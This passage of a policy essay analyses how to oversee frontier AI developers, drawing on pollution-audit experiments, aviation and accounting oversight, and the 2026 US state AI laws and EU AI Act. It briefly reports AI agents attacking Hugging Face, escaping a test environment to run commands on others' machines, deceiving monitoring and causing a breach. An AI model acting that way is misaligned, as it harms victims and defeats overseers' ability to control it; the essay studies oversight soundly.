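If developers have to grant access, their agreement no longer helps the overseer tell them apart. With a penalty of 12 for refusing, the concealing developer loses 5 by accepting and 12 by refusing, so it accepts like everyone else. The overseer learns nothing from its consent, but she can see its logs. She is usually better off, since finding a violation is better than suspecting one.

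The company may also control what inspectors see. If the concealing developer can choose which weeks they look at, it might reduce its loss from 15 to 7, and it will then accept inspection for a net gain of 3. OpenAI set limits of this kind on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research mainly studied the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, which *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes as the period OpenAI defined as in scope. That period began after the warning in May and the security incident of 5 July, the events that would reveal most about the company's own conduct.

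There is an innocent explanation. OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine what the agents did, and the agents did most of it that week. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what their report noted. METR also received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and called this an excellent precedent. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the summary also appeared, objected to the restrictive terms and wanted "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", referring to the American agency that investigates plane crashes. The access was valuable for learning about the agents, but much less useful for diagnosing OpenAI than access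 whose dates the investigators had chosen.

Faking is a problem even when the company can't choose the dates. If tidying its records costs 3 and full access then costs the ordinary 4, the company's total is 7 instead of 15, so it again accepts full access. Inspectors can make faking more expensive by comparing the logs with records that the company doesn't control, such as a victim's. Hugging Face published its own account of the attack on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's full report, so a very different account from OpenAI would have been risky.

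A law could require a basic level of access and let developers offer more, for example by letting investigators choose the dates and publish without approval. A developer that volunteered more would still give the overseer some evidence of good faith. A developer that declined would still have to open its logs, and the overseer would know to inspect it first.

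## Who checks the auditors and regulators

Open logs help the public only if whoever reads them understands them and reports what she finds. Overseers can be self-interested or careless, just as developers can. A self-interested official may go easy on a company that could hire her next year, and an auditor may do the same for a client that could drop him. A careless overseer may leave a warning unread, as Australia's cybersecurity staff did for almost 36 hours after OpenAI wrote to them about the Medicare breach. Political scientists use the term "capture" for cases where an overseer ends up serving the companies she oversees.

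Farrant and Paganelli think James Buchanan's version of Hume's maxim overlooks this problem. Buchanan compared government to a pet tiger that needs a muzzle, meaning constitutional limits on its power. Unlike a real muzzle, which works whatever its maker's character, a legal limit works only if somebody writes a good one and then enforces it. Farrant and Paganelli argue that Buchanan tacitly relied on angels to do both. The economist Gordon Tullock had made a similar objection to constitutional rules in 1987, writing that "whatever enforces them is itself unbounded".

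On their reading, Hume didn't have to assume that the British constitution's designers were selfless, because nobody had designed it. It came out of centuries of bargaining between rival groups that each wanted to stop the others from taking too much. Hume thought that anyone powerful enough to rewrite it alone would never give that power up, and cited Oliver Cromwell as an example.

Legislators drafting an AI law don't have centuries to refine it, but they can still use rivalry. If they appoint an inspector to watch the inspectors, somebody has to watch her too. Hume's approach would be to give several overseers selfish reasons to catch each other's failures.

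### Auditors who wrote what their clients wanted

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, decided that government inspections weren't controlling pollution. It made highly polluting plants hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and the regulator. The scheme sensibly barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports.

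*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied industrial plants that chose and paid their own auditors. It found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors apparently weren't taking all the measurements.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 in the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

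- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), which covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

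Near the end, the same colleges also back-checked some plants in the ordinary system. Auditors there had reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles from their boilers, but the back-checks put 59 per cent above it. The auditors' figures also tended to fall just below the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it:

| Particle readings just below the limit | In auditors' reports | In back-checks |
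|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported compliance in 29 per cent of readings. The reform cut that rate by about 80 per cent.

Pollution also fell at the plants in the reformed system, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, puts the fall at 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The plants seem to have known that the regulator usually threatened closure or cut off the electricity when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but rarely when it was only slightly over.

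Some audit firms were simultaneously auditing plants that chose and paid them and plants that did neither, and they reported more honestly on the second group. Trying to sort these firms into honest and dishonest ones would not have helped an overseer.

The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. The pollution levels auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Two years may also be too short for auditors to learn to collude with the people who check them. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

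Inspecting firms more often did less to reduce pollution. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), gives preliminary results from a parallel experiment that roughly doubled government inspections, from two a year to four. Officials cited more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly, perhaps because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty.

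Gujarat adopted the audit reform statewide in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so officials can't steer a friendly one to a favoured plant. The new rules also include preset fees and rechecks by experts, according to *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms* by 3ie, a funder of the study.

### Boeing's employees and Enron's accountants

Manufacturers of American aircraft both pay for and do some of the checking. Under a programme that Congress mandated, the FAA delegates part of the certification of a new aircraft to its maker, as Good Morning America explains. Boeing employees therefore did some of the FAA's work on the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, after a flight-control system pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people.

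The majority staff of the House Transportation Committee investigated the 737 Max crashes for 18 months and blamed them on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The FAA had sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes* reports that several Boeing engineers and test pilots had raised concerns about the flight-control system involved, but nobody fixed the problems. The FAA still found that the plane met its standards.

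FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reports that an outside panel of safety experts defended the process, recommending some changes but opposing any systematic dismantling of delegation. The panel's position has merit because many of the people who know an aircraft well enough to check it work for the company that built it, and the same is true of frontier models. An AI overseer who relies on a developer's staff should at least give them a protected way to report problems, though that wouldn't help if she ignored her own experts.

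The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Until then, American accounting firms had reviewed the quality of each other's work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit body that decides who may audit listed companies, inspects their audits and can fine the auditors.

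Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested whether public oversight of auditors made company accounts more believable. The oversight took effect at different times for different companies, depending on their auditor and financial year-end, so the researchers could separate its effect from other market changes. Investors responded more strongly to a company's earnings news once the oversight applied to it, presumably because they trusted the figures more. The stronger response isn't direct evidence that the figures became more accurate.

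Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't do so. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, has also had trouble with its own staff. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because former board employees it had hired helped it learn which of its audits the board was about to inspect.

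### How much an AI audit can establish

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a similar board for AI auditors. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell outsiders how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditor gets | What she can conclude | What she takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks or months to test one system, with some internal information | She found no glaring dangers or gaps between policy and documents | Most of what the company says |
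| 2. Moderate | Months of access to internal records, staff and several systems | The company followed its own procedures in the areas she checked | That those areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving her |
| 3. High | Years of full access, with the right to examine anything | She would have found most concealment | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
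| 4. Very high | Continuous checks on hardware and records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The company isn't hiding anything important, even if it is determined to cheat | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat |

By one very rough estimate, a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

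The higher levels also cover more of the company. An auditor can be right about a developer's public chatbot and still mislead people about the developer's overall safety, because the developer may be using a more capable model internally with fewer restrictions. The chatbot can also change within days of the audit if the developer gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the conditions they depend on change.

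Deception is hard to rule out because an auditor needs to know that the developer has left nothing out. Suppose a developer carried out 40 large training runs last year and skipped the safety tests on one. An auditor who examines eight runs at random has a 20 per cent chance of picking that one. But if the developer left the run off the list, she can examine every run on it and find nothing wrong. She needs a complete account of what the developer's computers did. A level 3 auditor has one, but she assumes that the developer hasn't tampered with the equipment that produced it. At level 4, auditors also test the equipment, and separate teams try to defeat the checks.

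Brundage and colleagues think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. For now, they recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The levels correspond roughly to the three kinds of developer. A level 1 audit is most useful with a well-meaning developer, because the auditor can believe what she is told, although the developer may be wrong about things she didn't test. Level 2 would catch a good deal of carelessness, such as a team that doesn't follow the company's written procedure. Level 3 would catch most self-interested developers that hide things, and level 4 is for those that will exploit any gap in the checks. An overseer who doesn't know which kind she faces would want level 4, but nobody can provide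 it yet, and the audits available now depend on the developer being fairly honest.

An audit can deter lies even if it can't catch all of them. In Gujarat, repeating a fifth of the readings with ordinary equipment was part of a package that prevented most false reports. If the penalties were large enough, a level 2 auditor who catches only some false statements could deter a company that weighs the consequences of lying. But a developer can hide a training run much more easily than a factory can hide a chimney, so the overseer would still need evidence from outside the developer's systems.

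### A small market that depends on its clients

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI at the end of 2025. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. These evaluators mostly tested models rather than the companies that built them. Philanthropists and AI developers provided most of the funding, except at the government institutes.

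Developers also chose which evaluators got access. They negotiated confidential contracts that could limit what evaluators saw and published, and some didn't name the evaluators they used. An evaluator that embarrassed a developer might not get access to its next model, so even a non-profit that takes no money from developers has a reason to soften its criticism.

Auditors gained deeper access in 2026, but that access still largely depended on developers' consent. OpenAI set the main dates for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It also chose the four outside monitors it announced in November, and could choose different ones next year. Demand for audits will grow because Illinois will require them annually from 2028.

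Many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* stand to benefit from that demand. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, promotes AI auditing, and several co-authors work for groups that test models. The paper openly acknowledges the conflict of interest and urges progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit. It also recommends that lead auditors own no shares in those companies. That rule would exclude some of the best-qualified people, since many AI experts have worked for a frontier developer and hold its stock.

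### Giving auditors someone else to please

Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. The Gujarat experiment could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year. If only five auditors could handle a frontier developer, each would soon meet the same companies again and might still want to stay on good terms with them. Auditors also have different skills, and an expert on biological weapons can't take over an audit of data-centre security. An official could draw the lead auditor at random and let her hire specialists. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business, as they surely do with AI.

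Pooled fees would be affordable. If ten developers each needed $5 million of auditing a year, the pool would need $50 million, which is 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a single company that takes in $50 billion. Deciding who controls the pool is harder. Developers might underfund it, and so might a government that wants its own AI companies to win. A levy fixed by law would make underfunding more difficult. Brundage and colleagues also raise the possibility that insurers could pay. An insurer wants an accurate picture of the risks it covers, but has little reason to pay for information about a catastrophe that its policy excludes. Whoever pays, auditors also need a legal right of access, because otherwise developers can still reward friendly auditors by showing them more.

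Back-checks would catch lazy auditors as well as dishonest ones. They are easiest when a second team can repeat a measurement, such as how a saved version of a model responds to a set of requests. They work less well for judgements about a company's safety culture. In Gujarat, the accuracy bonus rewarded auditors for agreeing with the back-checkers, which was reasonable for smoke because both measured it by the same standard procedures. A similar bonus for AI auditors would need care, because two auditors who use the same flawed test can agree and both be wrong.

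Rival auditors come closest to Hume's idea. A second auditor could review the first one's report and keep part of the penalty if the report turned out to be false. She would then have a selfish reason to look for mistakes, but also a reason to invent them, so the rules should make her pay the costs of a challenge that fails. The rivalry would be weak if both auditors hoped to work for the same developer later. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. KPMG's case suggests that an oversight board's staff need them too.

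None of these remedies does much about a regulator who receives an honest report and ignores it. The plants in Gujarat once asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the regulator wasn't following up on them. They lost, and their motives were questionable, but they had identified a real failure.

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed having public-interest groups check regulators. A group would see the same information as the regulator, take part in its negotiations with companies, and have the same right to sue. Companies might capture the group too, so other groups could compete to replace it.

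American environmental law already gives citizens some power to check regulators. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, citizens can sue a polluter, or sue the federal regulator for failing to perform a duty the law requires. They must usually give 60 days' notice, so the regulator has time to act first. Companies have to report their own discharges, and citizens can use those reports as evidence.

Advocacy groups have already sued AI developers, but a similar right to enforce safety rules would be harder to use. American federal courts generally require plaintiffs to show that they have been injured or soon will be, and a group worried about a future catastrophe may not be able to. Giving activists a developer's security plans could also help thieves. A law could let a few vetted representatives read the full audit, require a public summary, and allow suits in state courts, some of which have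 looser rules on who may sue. It should also make the groups disclose their donors, because a developer might pay one to harass a rival.

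## How current AI laws fare against each kind of developer

Auditors, regulators and campaigners can enforce only the duties that legislators have written into law. By December 2026, three American states and the European Union had passed laws that impose duties on frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has bound developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

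These laws rely mainly on disclosure. A developer has to say how it manages catastrophic risks, do what it said, and tell officials about the worst incidents. This works well for a well-meaning developer, but a self-interested one can easily afford the states' fines, and the laws do little to help a careless one.

### What the laws require

The state laws cover companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put most duties on those that also took in more than $500 million the year before. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), these large developers must:

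- publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year
- publish summaries of their risk assessments whenever they release a new model
- tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, about risks from models they use internally
- report critical safety incidents to the same office
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish them for going to the authorities

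Frontier developers with less revenue must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for those that don't. RAISE has the same gap.

New York and Illinois copied most of California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote RAISE before it took effect, also requires large developers to register with a new office in the state's financial regulator and pay the office's costs. Illinois requires registration and a yearly audit. Its audit and framework duties start a year after the law's other requirements, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

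| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; fines August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for safety staff | Nothing in RAISE itself | Special protection for safety staff | General EU whistleblower law |
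| Outside checks | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit | Outside evaluation before release, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies.

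### Developers write the rules they must follow

SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover, such as how the developer decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects model weights. The developer has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while RAISE requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Neither law sets a minimum standard for these practices, so a developer could comply by accurately describing a weak approach.

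A large developer can also face a fine for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. A developer that promises to stop any training run within a minute and takes two minutes has clearly broken its framework, but one that promises only "appropriate and timely measures" and takes two and a half hours could argue that it hasn't.

SB 53 also lets developers weaken their promises. In February 2026, when the law was in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The law required only that the company publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Publishing the reasons helps critics, but the change doesn't need the state's approval.

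The duty constrains developers somewhat when their promises are specific. In September 2026, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments, and the commitments in question were clear enough for an outsider to check.

In 2024 California's legislature had passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to have the ability to shut a model down before they could begin training it, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and created a state oversight board. Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he vetoed the bill because he thought it singled out large models regardless of how they were used and lacked an empirical basis. *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, recounts that the experts he then appointed recommended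 transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law's strategy as starting with transparency and using it to gather evidence for later rules. This is reasonable when officials know so little, and it keeps legislators from writing into law technical standards that would be out of date within months. But it depends on developers disclosing evidence that might lead to stricter rules.

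Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing in a letter to the committee that without a legal duty, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The law helps with this because rivals can no longer gain by publishing nothing. But a developer that follows a demanding framework can still lose ground to a rival that follows an undemanding one just as faithfully.

### Many serious incidents don't count

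The report that arrived on day forty concerned an agent that had escaped its test environment and run commands on other people's machines. Under SB 53 the company might not have had to report it at all. The law recognises only these critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to model weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage
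- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to make it do so, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

RAISE and SB 315 use almost the same list. If someone stole the weights of even the most dangerous model, the developer wouldn't have to tell any of these states until somebody got hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI's monitoring, and lawyers could argue at length about whether that deception happened outside a test designed to elicit it.

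An earlier version of SB 53 defined reportable incidents more broadly. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that the bill then covered any theft of model weights and any loss of control that damaged property. By September, legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, and some kinds of incident had to cause actual harm to count. Narrow definitions spare companies from filing trivial reports, but they can also exclude near misses, which an overseer most needs to hear about. Aviation regulators, for example, learn mostly from near misses.

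The laws also direct reports to state governments, which may pass them on but don't have to tell the victims. OpenAI could have reported the Medicare breach to California without telling the Australian government.

### Three days or fifteen

California gives developers 15 days to report a qualifying incident after "discovering" it. New York gives them 72 hours from deciding that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that would justify a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois counts from reasonable belief alone. All three states require developers to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

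When the reporting deadline starts matters as much as how many hours it allows. A developer in California might claim that it discovered an incident only when its lawyers finished their analysis, which would reward it for delaying that analysis. That argument is weaker in New York, where the clock can start before anyone at the company has reached a conclusion.

Suppose a developer learns on 1 May that a model has tricked its monitoring system, and plans to launch the model on 10 May. In New York it must report this to officials by 4 May, six days before the launch. In California it can launch first and report on 16 May. A self-interested developer would prefer California's longer deadline for that reason alone.

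Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce objected that even 15 days might not be long enough to establish the facts. But a developer can file a report before it knows what went wrong, because the report has to contain little more than the date, a short plain statement of what happened, and the reason it counts as an incident. All three laws also let developers amend reports later, so a well-meaning developer that is still investigating can send three sentences on the third day and correct them on the tenth.

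With the shorter deadline, staff may spend the first hours with lawyers when they should be containing the model, and officials will get more false alarms. The EU's code of practice deals with this by varying the deadline: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The developer sends a first report and adds details as it learns them.

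A careless developer can miss any of these deadlines because, if it isn't watching its agents, it doesn't learn the facts that would trigger them. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, and the company told Australia on 10 September. If such a breach had counted as a critical incident, a 72-hour deadline would have ended by 15 August and a 15-day one by 27 August. The 72-hour deadline would have cut at least 26 days from the delay after 12 August, but it would not have shortened the weeks before that date.

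Nobody outside the government can yet judge how well reporting works in California. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027.

### Less than a day's revenue

A company with revenue of $500 million, the threshold in all three states, takes in $1.37 million a day. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is therefore less than it earns between one midnight and the next. The comparison gets more lopsided as companies grow:

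| Annual revenue | Time needed to earn New York's $1m | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|
| $500m | 17.5 hours | €15m |
| $5bn | 1 hour 45 minutes | $150m |
| $50bn | 10.5 minutes | $1.5bn |

The EU can fine an AI developer up to 3 per cent of its annual revenue, which is about 11 days' revenue for a company of any size, or €15 million if that is more.

If the overseer detects one breach in four, a $1 million fine deters only breaches that gain the company less than $250,000. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine deters breaches that gain it up to $375 million. That might be enough to stop a company from hiding an awkward test result, but not from skipping tests if it thinks winning the race is worth trillions.

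American fines apply to each violation, so they can add up. A developer that hid ten incidents in New York could owe $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others. The total would be $28 million, which the larger company earns in about five hours.

All the American maximums are much lower than the ones legislators first proposed. SB 1047's penalties for causing harm could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first offence and 30 per cent for later ones, or $100 million and $300 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing. SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million until September 2025. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, close to California's. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King, which calls the final stakes modest,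 says Governor Kathy Hochul pressed for the reduction. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says she had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million.

The business groups complained that even $1 million was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. The complaint about paperwork is reasonable, but a maximum has to suit the worst violation, and courts can impose less for a missing form because the laws tie the amount to the violation's severity.

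The laws treat honest mistakes unevenly. In California and New York, a false statement about risk isn't a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This protects a well-meaning developer that turns out to be wrong, but not a sincere but careless one that had no reasonable basis for what it said. The exception doesn't cover late reports. The EU's fines explicitly cover carelessness, since they apply to developers that break the rules "intentionally or negligently", but a fine doesn't give a developer skills it lacks, such as how to search a log.

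Developers might also treat a fine with a low maximum as a price for breaking the law, as the parents in Haifa may have done with theirs. SB 53 has some protection against this because developers still have to obey every other law. Unlike SB 53, California's unfair-competition law lets courts order the changes and surrender of profits that the state wants from OpenAI. A developer with good lawyers would worry more about that kind of case than about SB 53's fines.

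### Who may speak up, and who checks

California's whistleblower protections are designed for companies that would rather keep something quiet. If a safety employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A large developer must also send monthly updates to anyone who complains anonymously, and share complaints every quarter with its directors, except any director accused in the complaint. The monthly updates could also help at a careless company, since somebody has to find out what happened to each warning.

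SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who finds something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal acts. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, including the outside testers who look for dangers in models. An earlier version of RAISE protected employees and contractors, but the final one has no whistleblower section. Business groups had argued that existing law was sufficient and that a special rule for one industry would cause confusion.

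None of this gives an employee a financial reason to come forward. Federal securities law rewards whistleblowers with up to 30 per cent of the fine, but copying that wouldn't achieve much. The reward from a $1 million fine would be at most $300,000, which may be less than a safety researcher's shares are worth.

Illinois's audit requirement best suits careless developers. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to describe where a developer has departed from the law, examine its internal controls, and recommend improvements if there are departures. If two of a company's teams each assume the other is handling incident reports, the auditor could alert the company to a problem it didn't know it had.

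However, the auditor mostly checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so she can find that it kept all its promises even if the promises were poor. The audit section doesn't require the developer to follow her advice. The developer may forbid her to take notes or copy documents, and the public sees only a redacted report. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did.

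These audits won't begin until 2028, because amendments to the Illinois bill moved the date back from 2027. The Daily Herald reports that changes to the bill also addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency about auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. California's legislators had planned to wait until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but then dropped the audit requirement. Some delay was sensible with so few qualified auditors, but models may change a great deal before the first audit.

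### The provisions side by side

The assumption behind each provision is clearest from what happens when a different kind of developer is subject to it:

| Provision | Kind of developer it assumes | Well-meaning | Self-interested | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Well-meaning | Sets itself demanding standards and follows them | Makes vague promises that it can hardly break | Writes good standards but doesn't carry them out |
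| Incident report | Well-meaning | Reports early and corrects details later | Reads the definition narrowly and uses all the time allowed | Doesn't notice the incident, so the clock never starts |
| Whistleblower protection | Self-interested | Seldom needs it, but hears bad news sooner | Has to worry about its safety staff, who get no reward for speaking | Benefits only if an employee sees the problem |
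| Independent audit (Illinois) | Careless | Pays for a check it would probably pass | Has more to hide, but picks the auditor | Learns where it departs from its own procedures |
| Fine (states) | Self-interested | Risks a penalty for honest lateness | Treats $1m as a business expense | Pays, and may look harder next time |

Of the measures in state AI laws, audits are the only one mainly useful against carelessness, and only Illinois requires them. The fines and whistleblower rules are meant for self-interested developers, but they are weak.

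A careless developer may also need someone to stop it. The three state laws don't let officials halt a training run or a release before it does harm. New York and Illinois come closest, because a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in either state without a current registration. But a developer registers in New York by filing contact details and the names of its main owners, without having to show that it is competent. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, so a company could operate there unregistered for a year for $365,000 in penalties. The European Commission has a much stronger power, because it can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, but that power isn't designed for an emergency inside a company's own computers.

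### Small changes and their costs

A few amendments would make these laws more motive-robust without turning them into another SB 1047.

The least expensive change would help careless developers. New York could require each developer to report regularly either that it has checked its systems and found no incidents, or what incidents it found. This might not need new legislation, because RAISE lets the office add reporting requirements that promote safety. Preparing the report might take one employee a day each week. RAISE already requires developers to name three people to answer the state's questions, so if a report didn't arrive, the office could phone one of them even if another had left.

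Legislators could also require unannounced drills in which a developer has to stop a model. Two drills a year that each interrupted a training run for an hour would take up about 0.02 per cent of the year's computing time, not counting the work of restarting. Such drills would reveal faults like OpenAI's failed automatic shutdown in September 2026.

The definition of an incident should include stolen weights and models that escape their developer's control, even if nobody gets hurt. This would give officials more to read. At four hours a report, one official would need about eight weeks to read about the roughly 80 losses of control that California says OpenAI has admitted. To keep well-meaning developers willing to report doubtful cases, the law could promise not to penalise mistakes they admit, with exceptions for recklessness like those in aviation. The state would then need investigators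 who could tell mistakes from deliberate shortcuts.

For self-interested developers, legislators could set the maximum fine for concealment as a share of revenue, as Europe does. Companies would fight this hard, and might tell staff to write less down. Legislators could offer them the 60 days they asked for to correct paperwork errors, as long as this grace period excluded incident reports. Legislators should also extend the fines to smaller frontier developers because, as the business groups themselves pointed out, a small company can build a dangerous model.

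A clause like the one in SB 1047, allowing the attorney general to ask a judge to order a stop to a dangerous activity, would fill the largest gap. Judges would occasionally order a stop by mistake, but OpenAI's eleven-day pause suggests that a large developer could survive that. However, judges need evidence, and without drills, logs or earlier audits, the attorney general would often have none until after the harm.

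An early version of Illinois's audit would supply some of that evidence. In 2027, auditors could check just a developer's logs and incident reports, which would take fewer specialists than auditing its whole framework. This might cost around $500,000, or 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company at the threshold.

### Congress could replace all of this

Legislators in Illinois hoped that California, New York and Illinois would together set a national standard. They estimated that the three states account for about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer that must comply in all three is likely to use the same procedures everywhere.

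The White House has tried to limit state AI laws with an executive order that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains. The privacy group EPIC has contested every such move since December 2025, and argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that neither a president nor an agency can erase these laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, though a court might block one in response to a lawsuit.

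Congress could override the states, but by early December 2026 it hadn't. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from June by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, but also required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

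That draft might have improved on the state laws for careless developers, since its audits would be twice as frequent as Illinois's. Whether it would have done so for other developers would depend on what the auditors could see and what happened to a company that failed an audit. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' victory in the November midterms, but says the victory could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

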